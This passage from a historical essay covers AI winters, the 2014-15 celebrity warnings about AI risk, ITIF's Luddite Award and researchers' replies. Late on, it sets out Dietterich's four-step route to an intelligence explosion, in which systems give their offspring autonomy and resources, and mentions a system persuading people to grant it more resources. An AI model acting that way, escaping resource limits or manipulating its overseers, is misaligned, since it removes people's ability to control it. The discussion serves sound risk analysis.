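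Researchers often speak of an earlier winter too. In 1973 the mathematician James Lighthill wrote a report for Britain's Science Research Council that strongly criticised AI work in British universities. The council cut its AI funding, and Phillips says British AI took ten years to recover. According to *There Was No 'First AI Winter'* in Communications of the ACM, the council had commissioned the report specifically to justify withdrawing money from Donald Michie's laboratory in Edinburgh, the country's most important AI centre.

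In the United States, the roboticist Hans Moravec remembered DARPA deciding to teach some researchers a lesson by cutting contracts worth $2 million a year to almost nothing. *Broken Promises & Empty Threats* (Garvey, 2018) quotes his explanation that the researchers had promised too much in their first proposals, felt they couldn't promise less in the next ones, and so promised more.

AI as a whole probably did not shrink in the 1970s. The AI group within the Association for Computing Machinery, a professional society, grew from 1,241 members in 1973 to 3,500 by mid-1978. Nilsson (2013), in *Boomtimes*, says that the promise of applications kept up overall funding. *Developments in Artificial Intelligence*, a history of federal support, reports that DARPA moved money out of robotics and demanded more practical results, but that funding for the three leading university laboratories did not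 fall much. Any DARPA cuts fell hardest on a few famous laboratories. Researchers from those laboratories later gave the keynote speeches and wrote the memoirs, so the field may remember the decade as worse than it was for most researchers.

Nobody disputes the later collapse, and many senior researchers of 2014 had experienced it. LeCun, for instance, had worked in the field since the mid-1980s.

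### How a warning resembles a sales pitch

Neither AI winter began with a warning that machines were dangerous. A critic who calls the celebrity warnings harmful hype therefore has to show that a threat can inflate expectations as a promise does. The argument is that someone who says machines may soon overpower us is also saying that they will soon be very powerful. People who believed this would expect more from AI than it could deliver, and some would invest in it. When they got ordinary software with ordinary faults, they would feel cheated and withdraw their money from good research as well as bad.

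The history of AI gives this some support. In 1958 Herbert Simon and Allen Newell, two of the field's founders, predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years and claimed that machines could already think, learn and create. The mathematician Richard Bellman complained that this was "not scientific writing". Simon and Newell replied that they were acting responsibly, because they wanted leading people to concern themselves with a development only a decade away. In Garvey's account, their statements helped to persuade the newly founded DARPA to pay for a decade of research.

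Edward Feigenbaum, the Stanford professor who promoted expert systems, used fear much more deliberately. In 1981 he praised Japan's new $500 million computing project at a conference in Tokyo, then toured American computer science departments at his own expense to warn of the threat from Japan. In a 1983 book, he and Pamela McCorduck argued that Japan was trying to become the world's dominant industrial power. DARPA's $1 billion programme followed within months, and Feigenbaum later said the book "definitely helped sell that project". Europe committed $1.5 billion over five years to its own programme, and Britain $500 million. Garvey concludes that "a threat is just as good as a promise". The computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum pointed out at the time that, 25 years earlier, American researchers had described the same goals Japan was now pursuing as nearly achieved.

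Feigenbaum's campaign shows that warning of a threat can raise money for AI and also leave the field open to a backlash. But it only partly resembles the warnings of 2014. Feigenbaum warned about a rival country, and the natural response was to spend more on AI, whereas Musk warned about AI itself and proposed regulation. An investor who believed Feigenbaum had a clear reason to buy expert systems, but one who believed Musk might conclude either that AI was about to become valuable or that it was best left alone.

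In May 2026 LeCun added an accusation about motive, telling people not to listen to chief executives because they have an interest in "propping up the power of the products they sell", as Fortune (2026) reported. He was talking mainly about predictions of mass unemployment, but he also called fears of extinction wrong and destructive, according to the Axios interview that Fortune drew on, *AI godfather Yann LeCun's blunt advice for the AI age* (2026). The accusation does not fit 2014 very well, though a warning can inflate expectations whatever the speaker's motive. Hawking had no AI products to sell, and Gates no longer ran Microsoft. Musk did have money in two AI companies, but he said he was not looking for a return from one of them, Vicarious.

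### Disappointment and fear

A backlash could also happen without disappointment. People might believe the warnings, become frightened, and press governments to restrict AI or funders to stop paying for it. The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a Washington think tank, worried about this and claimed that alarm would cause AI research to lose its funding.

Critics of hype often mention disappointment and fear together, although a disappointed investor believes that AI does too little and a frightened legislator believes that it will soon do too much. The two AI winters are evidence only about disappointment, because funders cut budgets after concluding that the technology did not work well enough, not because they feared it. The Wikipedia article *AI winter*, as it stood in October 2014, described a chain reaction that begins with pessimism among AI researchers and then spreads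 to the press. Senator does describe a possible winter caused by fear, but it starts with a real disaster, after which governments impose sweeping regulations and funding dries up.

In October 2014 Michael Jordan, a leading machine learning researcher at Berkeley, predicted a "big-data winter" in an interview with Gomes (2014), *Machine-Learning Maestro Michael Jordan on the Delusions of Big Data*. He said that companies had overpromised without serious analysis and that within two to five years people would declare that big data had come and gone. It would then be very hard to get money for data analysis, and the backlash would hurt many important projects. He compared the companies to engineers who build thousands of bridges without any science, so that many of the bridges fall down.

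Jordan spoke before Musk made his remark about summoning the demon, so he was not answering him. He was criticizing companies and the press, but he did not excuse his colleagues. When Gomes objected that academics are often desperate for journalists to write about them, Jordan agreed that "it's a partnership". Asked about the singularity, a popular name for the moment when machine intelligence escapes human control, he said that he luckily never met people who believed in it. He regarded the idea as part philosophy and part literature, and said it had given him no ideas about algorithms. He dismissed the singularity, but did not say that talk of it would bring on an AI winter.

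He defined hype as claims made without understanding what the real problems are, or without understanding that they will take decades to solve. The second part of that definition may well cover a warning about the next five years, but it does not cover one that allows for decades of further work, however frightening that warning is.

### Which researchers remembered

If bad memories explain the hostility to the warnings, researchers with the worst memories should have been the most hostile. In the lecture *The Social Construction of AI as Existential Risk*, the sociologist Vassilis Galanos similarly claims that researchers in symbolic AI, the tradition of programming explicit rules and logic that produced expert systems, were wary of past AI winters and often criticised the idea of AI as an existential risk. Galanos says they also distanced themselves from neural networks, which they called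 advanced statistics.

Neural-network researchers had avoided the name "AI", partly because of disputes within the field and partly because they feared unrealistic expectations. During the boom in expert systems, the standard textbooks barely mentioned their methods, and the researchers worked under labels such as "machine learning" and "pattern recognition". McDermott had foreseen that people would rename their projects to survive an AI winter, but these researchers were using other names before it came. They took up the AI label again when their methods began to succeed.

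Galanos does not claim that neural-network researchers accepted the warnings, and the best-known cases don't split clearly between those researchers and others. LeCun and Ng, who both built their careers on neural networks, were among the most prominent critics, while Russell, who wrote one of the warnings, came from outside that community. LeCun also had reasons for his view unrelated to funding, such as his belief that a machine would have no urge to dominate. The memory of the winters probably made researchers more likely to see the warnings as hype, but it doesn't predict very well who spoke out.

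### Whether anyone said the danger was close

The disappointment argument assumes the warnings were about a danger that would arrive soon. Defenders of the warnings can reply that a warning about a distant danger gives nobody a reason to expect more from present systems, because it isn't about those systems.

A made-up example shows when this reply works. Suppose an investor thinks there is a 10% chance that very powerful machines will arrive within ten years. A well-connected businessman then says that the danger is five years away. The investor reckons that such a man would say this with a probability of 60% if powerful machines really were close and 20% if they were not. By Bayes' rule, the chance that they are close rises to

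(0.10 × 0.60) / (0.10 × 0.60 + 0.90 × 0.20) = 25%.

Now suppose he says only that machines might be dangerous in the long run. If he is just as likely to say this whether or not powerful machines are close, the investor learns nothing about the next ten years, and the figure stays at 10%.

Most of the celebrity warnings were of the second kind. Hawking gave the BBC no date, Gates and the Independent article discussed a timescale of decades, and Bostrom did not claim that a breakthrough was near. The reply holds for all of them, at least judging by their own words.

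It does not work for Musk's comment on Edge, which gave a range of five to ten years. Musk claimed knowledge that outsiders lacked, so readers could not check what he said. Companies hint at secret products in a similar way, although Musk was probably not trying to sell anything in a private email. His other warnings gave no dates, though "we're summoning the demon" does sound like something already under way.

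The press made the warnings seem more urgent, as Business Insider did with its references to killer robots. In Popular Science, Sofge welcomed Gates to "the A.I. panic of 2015", although Gates had hardly sounded panicked. Sofge was trying to calm people, and he included one researcher's view that even a machine as intelligent as a mouse was a long way off. But a reader who saw only the opening would have got the impression that some very clever people were panicking.

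Headlines exaggerated the views of sceptics such as Jordan as well as those of the alarmists. The headline on his interview referred to the "delusions" of big data. *Thoughts on big data from Michael Jordan* (Domagoj, 2014) relays his objection that he did not think big data "a delusion at all" and considered it transformative.

### Thirty years of the *New York Times*

In *Long-Term Trends in the Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence* (2016), Ethan Fast of Stanford and Eric Horvitz of Microsoft measured how *New York Times* coverage of AI changed from January 1986 to the middle of 2016. They picked out every paragraph that contained "artificial intelligence", "AI" or "robot" from more than three million articles, which gave them just over 8,000 paragraphs. Three paid workers read each one, rated its attitude to AI on a five-point scale from pessimistic to optimistic, and marked which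 of a list of hopes and concerns it expressed. One of the concerns was losing human control of powerful AI.

The share of AI articles expressing this fear had more than tripled since the 1980s. But optimistic articles outnumbered pessimistic ones by two or three to one over the thirty years, and both kinds multiplied after 2009. If readers overestimated what AI could do, more hopeful articles than fearful ones could have given them that impression.

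Coverage of AI also began to climb steeply before the celebrity warnings, in late 2009, after a front-page story about a meeting at Asilomar in California. One of the study's examples of the fear of losing control is a 2009 article about computer scientists debating whether to limit some research. Horvitz had co-chaired the panel behind the Asilomar meeting, so researchers had brought this worry into the newspaper five years before Musk did. By 2015 the *Times* was naming Musk and Hawking when it discussed machines without morals, but the study does not measure how much of the later increase they caused.

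The tripling is based on only 231 mentions of losing control in thirty years, fewer than eight a year on average. To avoid missing too many mentions, Fast and Horvitz counted a paragraph if at least one of the three workers who read it had marked it. When they tested this rule on another concern, military uses of AI, about a fifth of the paragraphs it picked out did not belong. Requiring two workers to agree would have removed these mistakes but missed about 40% of the genuine paragraphs.

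One newspaper also doesn't represent the whole public, so as a check, Fast and Horvitz trained a program to recognise the fear in Reddit posts from 2010 to 2015. They found a similar trend. Reddit's users don't represent the whole public either, but their posts provide evidence from outside the *Times*.

The study also tracked complaints that AI was progressing too slowly. These peaked in 1988, at the start of the AI winter, and then became less common. They rose a little in the last years of the study, but many of the newer articles were about earlier disappointments. Up to mid-2016, there was little sign that the press was turning against AI for failing to deliver.

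### Whether disappointment followed

No winter followed later in the decade either. In June 2017 Jordan was still complaining of an "era of enormous hype of deep learning", according to Fortune (2017), which suggests that no winter had begun. The five years Jordan had given ended in October 2019, and Senator's history of the field records no winter after the mid-1990s. Musk's ten years ended in November 2024 without a catastrophe. Companies invested more than $252 billion in AI that year, according to figures Senator cites.

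This does not prove that the warnings were harmless. The success of deep learning could have hidden a small loss of trust, and nobody can know how much money the field would have attracted if Musk had kept quiet. But a failed warning also does less damage than a failed promise. A company that paid $140,000 for a Lisp machine and found no use for it lost that money. Someone who expected a dangerous machine by 2024 and didn't get one mostly just had less to worry about, unless the warning had persuaded him to invest.

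The public can also now judge the technology for itself. LeCun told TIME that the current wave of hype differs from earlier ones mainly because people have something to play with. Someone who uses a chatbot every day has less need to rely on a celebrity's warning to guess what AI can do.

Senator thinks the present boom could still end in disillusionment, in a gradual return to realism, or in a transformation of the world that justifies the excitement. He cites a finding that 95% of companies' pilot projects with generative AI were failing. He advises researchers to be careful about their own claims because, he says, their enthusiasm for expert systems helped bring on the last AI winter. If investors lose patience with today's AI companies, those companies' own promises will be a much more likely cause than anything Musk, Hawking or Gates said in 2014.

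## The Luddite Award and the quarrel over research funding

In January 2016 the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank, gave its Luddite Award, a mock prize for obstructing technology, to "alarmists" about AI, including Musk and Hawking. Its president, Robert Atkinson, had argued since the previous summer that such alarm would cost AI research its funding. Members of the public chose the winner, so the prize doesn't show what the AI field thought of the celebrity warnings. Some AI researchers took it as an insult to themselves.

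### The panel of June 2015

ITIF began with a public discussion in Washington on 30 June 2015. In its invitation, *Are Super Intelligent Computers Really A Threat to Humanity?*, ITIF named Musk and Gates as technologists who feared that computers might go out of control, and asked whether the sky was really falling.

Atkinson sat on the panel with Russell and three other guests. Nate Soares ran the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which Muehlhauser had headed before him. Manuela Veloso was a Carnegie Mellon University computer scientist who worked with robots, and Ronald Arkin was a roboticist and associate dean at Georgia Tech. *ITIF panel on superintelligence with Russell and Soares* (Krakovna, 2015) lists Russell as a board member of the Future of Life Institute (FLI), and both Russell and Veloso as FLI grant recipients.

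Russell said that AI researchers were all working on pieces of general-purpose intelligence and that if they succeeded they would drive the human race off a cliff, "but we kind of hope we'll run out of gas" first. CIO's *Will A.I. drive the human race off a cliff* (2015) reports that he suggested steering in a different direction instead. He thought the trouble would come from a machine that took in more information than people, looked further ahead and had slightly different goals. Giving it the right goals would be hard, partly because people don't agree on what they value.

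Soares denied that he wanted anyone to stop doing AI. According to FedScoop's *Is artificial intelligence a threat?*, he objected that thousands of person-years and billions of dollars a year went into making machines more capable, and very little time into making them conform to human goals. He also admitted that press coverage was often sensational. InsideSources reported that he found it hard to appear in a news article "without two pictures of the Terminator".

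Veloso was the most doubtful that such machines were coming. She said that robots that played football very well in 2050 would still not know how to scramble eggs. She compared AI to texting, which kills people when drivers do it, though nobody proposes to remove it from phones. But she too wanted research on safety. In ITIF's own summary of the event, *Will Super Intelligent Computers Become an Existential Threat to Humanity?*, she is the speaker who asks for more money to build protections into future AI.

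Arkin's position is harder to classify. He wanted governments to fund basic research first, and thought it made little sense to worry about safety without it, CIO reported. But he also said that AI researchers and roboticists should not decide the future of AI alone. "We are an arrogant crew," he told the audience. Afterwards he suggested to FedScoop that researchers who apply to the National Science Foundation, the main US funder of basic science, should have to explain the social implications of their work. He only wanted to make applicants think about those implications, without an ethics panel reviewing their explanations.

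Atkinson talked mostly about what AI could do for people, saying it would relieve poverty and cure diseases. He said the country should double or triple its AI research, but that apocalyptic talk pushed "in the exact opposite direction". He accused some of the other panellists of Luddism, after the English workers who smashed textile machinery in the early nineteenth century. But he agreed that work on safety should begin now, and even agreed with Russell that people should reject a technology if its risk is too high, whatever its benefits.

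Nobody on the panel wanted to stop AI research or opposed safety work. The panellists disagreed about timing, with estimates for superhuman machines ranging from 5 to 150 years, but they disagreed most sharply about whether researchers should tell the public that AI might kill everyone. Atkinson wanted the safety research without the publicity. That position is hard to hold, because somebody has to tell funders what the research is for, and when the money is public, those funders are politicians.

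### The nominees of December 2015

On 21 December, ITIF (2015) announced ten nominees for its annual Luddite Award and invited the public to vote online. It said the award was meant to draw attention to the year's worst obstruction of innovation. Musk was among the nominees, although the previous award had gone to four American states for stopping his company Tesla from selling cars directly to customers. The other nominees included the paper industry, for opposing electronic labels, and several states that had banned red-light cameras.

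Two of the ten nominees concerned AI, and the press often confused them. One was "alarmists" who predicted an AI apocalypse, and the other was campaigners for a ban on "killer robots", weapons that choose and attack targets without meaningful human control. In July 2015 FLI had published an open letter calling for such a ban. Its signatories included Hawking, Musk, the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, the linguist Noam Chomsky and many AI researchers.

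An autonomous weapon doesn't need superhuman intelligence, and it can be dangerous while doing exactly what its makers want. Bostrom worried about a machine that acts against its makers' wishes and that they can't stop. A researcher could therefore sign the weapons letter and still think, as Ng did, that superintelligence was centuries away.

Gizmodo treated the two nominations separately and objected to both. It quoted ITIF's argument that robots could reduce the risk to soldiers by replacing them, and that designers might program the weapons to attack only known enemy fighters. But Blum wrote in *The People Calling Elon Musk a Luddite Are Trolling the Future* that ITIF had listed the "alarmists" for signing the July letter. After the result came out, Bolton (2016) also treated the award as a response to that letter in *'Artificial intelligence alarmists' like Elon Musk and Stephen Hawking*.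 He wrote that ITIF had not directly named Musk and Hawking as nominees, although its announcement did name both.

Accounts also differed on whether Gates was included. ITIF's short announcement does not mention him, but The Kurzweil Library's *AI ‘alarmists’ nominated for 2015 ‘Luddite Award’* (2015) listed him as a nominee, and Russell and Tegmark complained that ITIF had called him out by name. His name probably came from the longer report that ITIF published on the same day as the announcement. ITIF did not name him in its January notice of the award, though IBTimes UK counted him among the winners. Patel, writing for the website Inverse, left Gates out and added Wozniak, who had signed the weapons letter.

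| Account | Named over AI alarm |
|---|---|
| ITIF's announcement of nominees, December 2015 | Musk, Hawking |
| The Kurzweil Library on the nominees | Musk, Hawking, Gates |
| ITIF's notice of the award, January 2016 | Musk, Hawking |
| IBTimes UK on the award | Musk, Hawking, Gates |
| Patel on the award | Musk, Hawking, Wozniak |

### Atkinson's case

The joke about Luddites distracted people from Atkinson's serious argument about research funding. Much AI research depends on public money, and the legislators who vote for it answer to voters. Atkinson doubted that any legislator would want to be known as "the godfather of the technology that destroyed the human race". He thought that if the alarm continued, the only AI research still funded could be work on controlling AI rather than developing it. People would then wait longer for better medicine, higher wages and other benefits AI might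 bring. In his view they would gain nothing from the delay, because fully autonomous machines were "more like a century than a decade" away.

The argument is stronger than it first looks, for two reasons. First, Atkinson himself called Musk and Hawking pioneers of science and technology, and a legislator can ignore a *Terminator* film more easily than the world's best-known physicist. Second, voters may punish a politician who funds a disaster, but nobody will blame one for cutting a grant that would have led to a cure.

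Soares had argued the other side at the panel, saying that even a 5% chance of AI wiping out the human race would be "a huge frickin' deal". Suppose, for illustration, that AI would save a million lives a year and that public alarm delays it by five years. The delay would lose five million lives, or about 0.07% of the seven billion people then alive. If the chance of extinction is 5%, the alarm still saves more lives on average than the delay loses, provided it lowers that chance below about 4.93%.

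On these numbers, the alarm needs to do only a tiny amount of good to outweigh the five million deaths. But if Ng was right that nobody could do productive work on the danger yet, the alarm would do no good and nothing would offset those deaths. The same calculation would justify alarm about anything that somebody claims has a 5% chance of killing everyone, so a lot depends on where the 5% comes from, and Soares offered that figure only as a hypothetical.

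Atkinson's case is weakest in its account of what the alarm was about. *Tech think-tank calls Tesla's Elon Musk a 'luddite'* (Price, 2015) quotes ITIF's summary of Bostrom's argument, in which AI advances until its goals are no longer compatible with ours and it seeks to "enslave or exterminate us". In Bostrom's argument, the AI's goal is wrong from the start, and catastrophe is plausible but not certain. ITIF also said it was too early to worry about "Skynet", the computer in the *Terminator* films, becoming self-aware, but Bostrom's argument doesn't require self-awareness.

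### Russell and Tegmark's reply

Russell and Tegmark replied on Christmas Eve, three days after the nominations, with *Think-tank dismisses leading AI researchers as luddites* (2015). They took ITIF to be making three claims and tried to rebut each. Both men were defending an organisation they helped to run, since Tegmark was president of FLI, which had published the weapons letter, and Russell also had a role there.

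Russell and Tegmark first objected to the word "Luddite". They pointed out that thousands of AI researchers had signed the two FLI open letters of 2015, one supporting beneficial AI and the other opposing autonomous weapons. They argued that if worrying about AI made someone a Luddite, then Alan Turing and Norbert Wiener, the founders of computer science and control theory, were Luddites too, because both had said that superhuman machines could cause problems for humanity. Russell and Tegmark said they wanted to keep AI research going by making sure that AI remained beneficial, not to slow it down.

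This is a good answer to the insult, because ITIF defined a Luddite as someone who seeks to hold back new technologies, and hardly anyone was spending more on new technology than Musk. But ITIF had nominated people who predicted an apocalypse, and signing a letter in favour of safety research did not commit a researcher to Musk's warning about summoning a demon. The promise not to slow AI down also had a limit. At the panel, Russell had wanted researchers to be able to halt before things got out of hand, and in 2023 FLI published an open letter asking for a six-month pause, which Ng and LeCun opposed.

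Russell and Tegmark compared the AI researchers who wanted a weapons ban to the biologists and chemists who had supported the bans on biological and chemical weapons. Both sciences had flourished since, and Russell and Tegmark cited President Nixon's view that a ban on biological weapons would not harm American security. The comparison shows that a science can survive a ban on one of its uses, but it doesn't address ITIF's claim that robots might spare soldiers and civilians. An AI ban might also be harder to enforce, since much the same software can guide a weapon or a delivery drone. Russell and Tegmark added that Atkinson seemed to want AI researchers to hide risks to humanity rather than endanger their funding.

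Their third rebuttal concerned long-term safety research, which they understood ITIF to consider unnecessary and bad for funding. They pointed out that ITIF had given no argument that the research was unnecessary. It had only declared that the remoteness of such machines "should not be debatable", but scientific questions, they said, are debatable by definition. ITIF's own panel had debated this question six months earlier, and some of the estimates were far shorter than a century. They also gave an early version of the argument about lead time that Russell later illustrated with an asteroid.

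Russell and Tegmark then made the opposite argument about funding, that safety research protects it. They cited the "Flash Crash", a sudden plunge in share prices in which automated trading played a part. If AI systems failed like this because nobody had worked out how to control them, they said, the public might lose confidence in AI and research might slow down. Their prediction was reasonable, but in 2015 they had no more evidence for it than Atkinson had for his.

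They did have evidence about funding. They said that AI had received more investment in the two years during which the debate intensified than ever before. Their main example was OpenAI, the new research company that Musk had helped to found with a pledge of $1 billion, "arguably the largest AI funding initiative in history".

### What the vote shows

The public vote lasted about a month, and ITIF announced the result on 19 January 2016. The AI alarmists won with 27% of the vote. In its announcement, ITIF described them as "a loose coalition of scientists and luminaries" who had stirred up fear and hysteria. Atkinson said he did not think Musk or Hawking was personally a Luddite, but that they had "done a disservice to the public". He also found it ironic that hardly anyone invested as much as Musk in advancing AI, including research to make it safe.

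The alarmists won 27% of the vote, when an even split among the ten candidates would have given each 10%. ITIF reported the percentage but not the number of voters. The voters were self-selected, and presumably either followed ITIF, a think tank that campaigns for faster innovation, or had seen the story in the news. ITIF also wrote the list of nominees, and its descriptions of them were not neutral. The result shows that more voters in one online poll picked AI alarm as the year's worst obstacle to innovation than picked any other nominee, but it can't show what AI researchers thought.

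The researchers who did speak about it can't be sorted into supporters and opponents of ITIF. Veloso agreed with Atkinson that people exaggerated the danger, although she had a grant from the organisation he was attacking. LeCun and Ng had criticised the warnings in 2015, but someone can think a fear is exaggerated without thinking that the people who express it are enemies of progress.

The strongest attack on the award itself was Perelman (2016), *Spike those “Luddite” Awards*, a post on the blog of the Association for Computing Machinery's magazine *Ubiquity*. It compared the award to the Golden Fleece Awards, which Senator William Proxmire gave out every month from 1975 to 1988 to shame government agencies for wasting money. Proxmire often targeted publicly funded research projects, and Pixar co-founder Ed Catmull thought that fear of public humiliation had discouraged researchers from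 taking risks. So ITIF was trying to promote innovation with a method that people had blamed for discouraging it.

Perelman also objected to the idea that innovation is always good. Criminal and terrorist networks innovate too, he wrote, and nobody calls people Luddites for supporting the treaty to protect the ozone layer. He added that the original Luddites were not fools, because the machines did threaten their jobs. He agreed with ITIF that some fears, such as those about vaccines, have no scientific support, but he thought the honest response was to explain what was wrong with them, since an insulting label only helps people avoid the argument.

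I put less weight on his suggestion that ITIF wanted to please the technology companies that fund it, because he introduced it with "perhaps" and did not try to prove it. His Golden Fleece example also supports Atkinson a little. If a senator's mockery could discourage research, then what famous people say in public can affect it, as Atkinson claimed about Musk and Hawking.

### Whether the money dried up

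Private funding for AI did not decline. In 2015 Russell and Tegmark described a pledge of $1 billion as perhaps the largest in the history of AI. In 2024 companies invested more than $252 billion in AI, according to figures that Senator cites. These figures do not show 250-fold growth, because the first is one organisation's pledge and the second is a whole year's investment by every company, but the gap is too large for any plausible adjustment to turn it into a decline.

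Money for controlling AI was not replacing money for developing it, either. Russell and Tegmark mentioned two grants for safety research, $10 million from Musk and $15 million from the Leverhulme Foundation. Soares had said that billions of dollars a year were going into more capable machines. Even if that meant only $2 billion, the grants' $25 million total was little more than 1% of a single year's spending.

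Atkinson's argument was mainly about legislators, though, so company spending is a poor test of it. A government can cut university grants while companies spend more. Testing the argument would require comparing public AI budgets before and after 2015 and finding out why legislators changed them. Neither side offered such figures. In its notice of the award, ITIF said that panic "could" discourage investment and was "likely" to erode support, but did not identify any grant or programme that had lost money because of the warnings.

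Rising investment would not prove that the warnings were harmless, even if public budgets had risen just as fast. If AI funding had grown from $10 billion to $100 billion, but would have reached $120 billion had Musk and Hawking said nothing, the warnings would have cost the field $20 billion even though funding had grown tenfold. The warnings may also have raised investment, since Musk's fears were part of the reason OpenAI was founded. A better test for harm would be whether AI funding grew more slowly in places where people took the warnings more seriously.

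Growth in the first year or two is even weaker evidence. Legislators have little reason to act on a danger that seems decades away, and they may remember the warning only when the technology starts to look powerful. If so, the effect Atkinson feared would come late, probably as laws.

### ITIF after the award

In June 2016, ITIF published a report on five "myths" about AI, the last of which was that AI would exterminate humanity. In the summary, ITIF again quoted Musk's remark about the demon and warned of "a real risk that policymakers will seek to retard its progress". It argued that AI systems are tools that people use, no different from shovels or tractors. AI systems in 2016 were much closer to tractors than to anything in Bostrom's book. But Russell was worried about machines that work out their own way of achieving a goal, which a shovel doesn't do. By making the comparison, ITIF assumed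 the answer to the question that he and Atkinson were arguing about.

By 2023 ITIF was mostly defending AI against regulation. In March it published *The Sky Is Not Falling* (2023), whose full title calls for accelerating AI instead of pausing it. In May Grady and Castro (2023), in *Tech Panics, Generative AI, and the Need for Regulatory Caution*, described a recurring cycle of panic about new technology. They asked policymakers to pause any new legislation aimed at generative AI (programs that produce text, images or music on request) until the hysteria was over. This advice is sound if the fear is a passing panic, but a policymaker who follows it can tell a panic from a justified fear only by waiting, and Russell had argued that by then it might be too late.

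In December 2023, ITIF analyst Hodan Omaar gave a statement to a US Senate forum on doomsday scenarios. In *Statement to the US Senate AI Insight Forum*, Omaar (2023) still considered it misleading to claim that AI developers were playing God, but she also advised policymakers on how to deal with existential risks from AI. Eight years earlier, ITIF had called it premature to worry about such risks.

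Atkinson is no longer ITIF's president, but ITIF's *Debate* (2026) lists him as a speaker on 3 October 2026 against the motion that the risks of AI outweigh its benefits. His successor is Daniel Castro, who had opened the panel in 2015. In September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced a bill, the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. In a statement from ITIF (2026), Castro called a ban on advances in AI "a profound mistake" that would sacrifice both medical breakthroughs and lower costs for families. He also said that advanced AI raised real questions that policymakers should keep taking seriously.

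The bill is better evidence that fear of AI can influence legislators than anything ITIF had in 2016. Two members of Congress have proposed banning superintelligence, which goes well beyond cutting a research budget. But an announced bill may never pass, and this one came more than a decade after Musk and Hawking spoke, when its sponsors could judge AI for themselves from the systems that companies were selling.

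## Researchers who took the problem seriously

Many researchers neither feared AI nor laughed at the fear, though press reports of 2015 mostly sorted people into those two groups. Some thought making AI safe was a proper subject for research but talk of human extinction was overdone. They included the president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), the field's main American society, and one of his predecessors. Others, above all Russell, thought the celebrities were right that there was a danger, even if they explained it badly. In January 2015 researchers of both kinds signed the same open letter, which much of the press reported as a warning of doom.

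### Horvitz and Gates

Horvitz, the former AAAI president, ran Microsoft Research's main laboratory and later co-wrote the study of *New York Times* coverage. In January 2015 the AAAI gave him a prize, and in a video marking it he mentioned the concern that people might lose control of some kinds of intelligence. "I fundamentally don't think that's going to happen," he said, according to BBC News' *Out of control AI will not kill us, believes Microsoft Research chief*. Gates then said on Reddit that he didn't understand why some people were unconcerned. BBC News' *Microsoft's Bill Gates insists AI is a threat* presented this as contradicting Horvitz, and so did HuffPost UK's *Microsoft Research Chief Says AI Is No Threat*, whose headline continues "Bill Gates Says It Is."

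Horvitz and Gates disagreed about how likely a loss of control was, but they hardly quarrelled. Horvitz had spoken first, and Gates's answer didn't mention him. Horvitz thought that AI systems might one day be conscious, but he was calm because he expected people to be "very proactive" about how they put such systems to use. *Artificial intelligence 'will not end human race'* (2015) quotes a Microsoft blog post in which he wrote that researchers would need to "remain vigilant" and be sure that systems in high-stakes areas behaved in accordance with our goals.

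Horvitz had also asked for research on the danger he doubted. In 2014 he wrote the plan for a hundred-year study of AI at Stanford. *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (Russell, Dewey and Tegmark, 2015) quotes a passage in which he asks whether superintelligences could threaten humanity and what research would help to prevent that. The AAAI panel he had co-chaired in 2008 and 2009 held a similar view. Its members were sceptical of an intelligence explosion and wanted the public to know how unlikely they thought it was, but they also wanted more research on preventing unexpected behaviour in complex systems.

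His forecast therefore depends partly on what researchers do. If AI stays under control because they take precautions, somebody has to persuade them to do so, and saying "that's not going to happen" is a poor way to persuade them.

### How to cause an intelligence explosion

The AAAI's president in 2015 was Thomas Dietterich, a machine learning researcher at Oregon State University. That year Edge asked its contributors what they thought about machines that think. Dietterich (2015), in *How To Create an Intelligence Explosion*, complained that people talked as if researchers were piling up "Smartonium", a substance that goes off like uranium once there is enough of it in one place. He argued that nobody would cause an intelligence explosion by accident. It would take a system that repeated four steps:

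1. The system does experiments on the world, because pure reasoning seldom produces new knowledge outside mathematics and parts of physics.
2. From the experiments, it discovers shortcuts that make very hard computations manageable.
3. It uses the shortcuts to design and build new computing devices and algorithms.
4. It gives these "offspring" the autonomy and resources to go through all the steps themselves.

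Intelligent machines need shortcuts because the computation needed to solve many problems exactly, such as finding the best strategy in a game, rises exponentially with the size of the problem. If each extra decision in a plan doubles the time it takes to find the best plan, a computer 1,000 times faster can handle only about ten more decisions in the same time, because 2¹⁰ is 1,024. A machine that did nothing but build faster copies of itself would soon gain very little from the extra speed.

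This is a better objection to Bostrom than the complaint that present computers are stupid, because it would apply to a clever computer too. It is not decisive, though, because people manage the same exponential problems with rough solutions, and a machine could do the same far better. Dietterich himself wrote that few computer scientists would claim to have found all the shortcuts.

He thought the first three steps were harmless and could be very useful. The danger came when a system gave its offspring autonomy, which no system he knew of had done. Nearly all the offspring would fail, but with enough of them "we cannot rule out the possibility of an intelligence explosion". Governments might regulate research on machines that design computers, but he expected such rules to be hard to enforce. He preferred to limit the resources a system could pass on. He said engineers do this every day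 when they test new devices. He called the idea of a "devious" system that talks people into giving it more resources great science fiction.

Engineers' everyday experience is a weak guide here, because the devices they test don't try to get around their limits. A company also has reasons to give a profitable system more computers and more freedom, so the limits would have to hold against the system's owners as well. But Dietterich concluded that people must not grant autonomy to systems they don't understand and can't control. Bostrom would agree, though the two disagree about how hard that would be.

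### The risks Dietterich and Horvitz put first

On 26 January 2015, two days before the BBC reported Horvitz's remarks, *Benefits and Risks of Artificial Intelligence* (Dietterich and Horvitz, 2015) responded to the "luminaries" who had spoken of a threat to humanity. The sentence that got most of the attention was "AI doomsday scenarios belong more in the realm of science fiction than science fact." A critic posted extracts on an online forum, in a post now titled "(misleading title removed)", and another member objected that he had stopped halfway through a paragraph. In the next sentence, Dietterich and Horvitz admitted that "a great deal of work" remained to be done on the risks of relying on AI.

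They published a longer version, *Rise of Concerns About AI*, in Communications of the ACM in October. It left out the line about science fiction. They still thought an intelligence explosion ran counter to what computer scientists know about the limits of computation, but allowed that machines that redesigned themselves might make "significant jumps". They wanted computer scientists to study every way people might lose control of machine intelligence, even if the risk was very small and far off. More urgently, they asked their colleagues to work on five risks that were already close.

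| Risk | Example | Remedy they suggest |
|---|---|---|
| Bugs | A learned program meets a situation that nobody foresaw | A second process that watches the program and steps in |
| Cyberattacks | An attacker tampers with the training data | Programs that learn to recognise malware and odd behaviour |
| The "Sorcerer's Apprentice" | A car told to reach the airport as fast as possible drives at 125 mph | Machines that work out what people mean, and ask when unsure |
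| Shared control | A pilot takes over from the autopilot without knowing what is going on | Machines that foresee the handover and brief the person |
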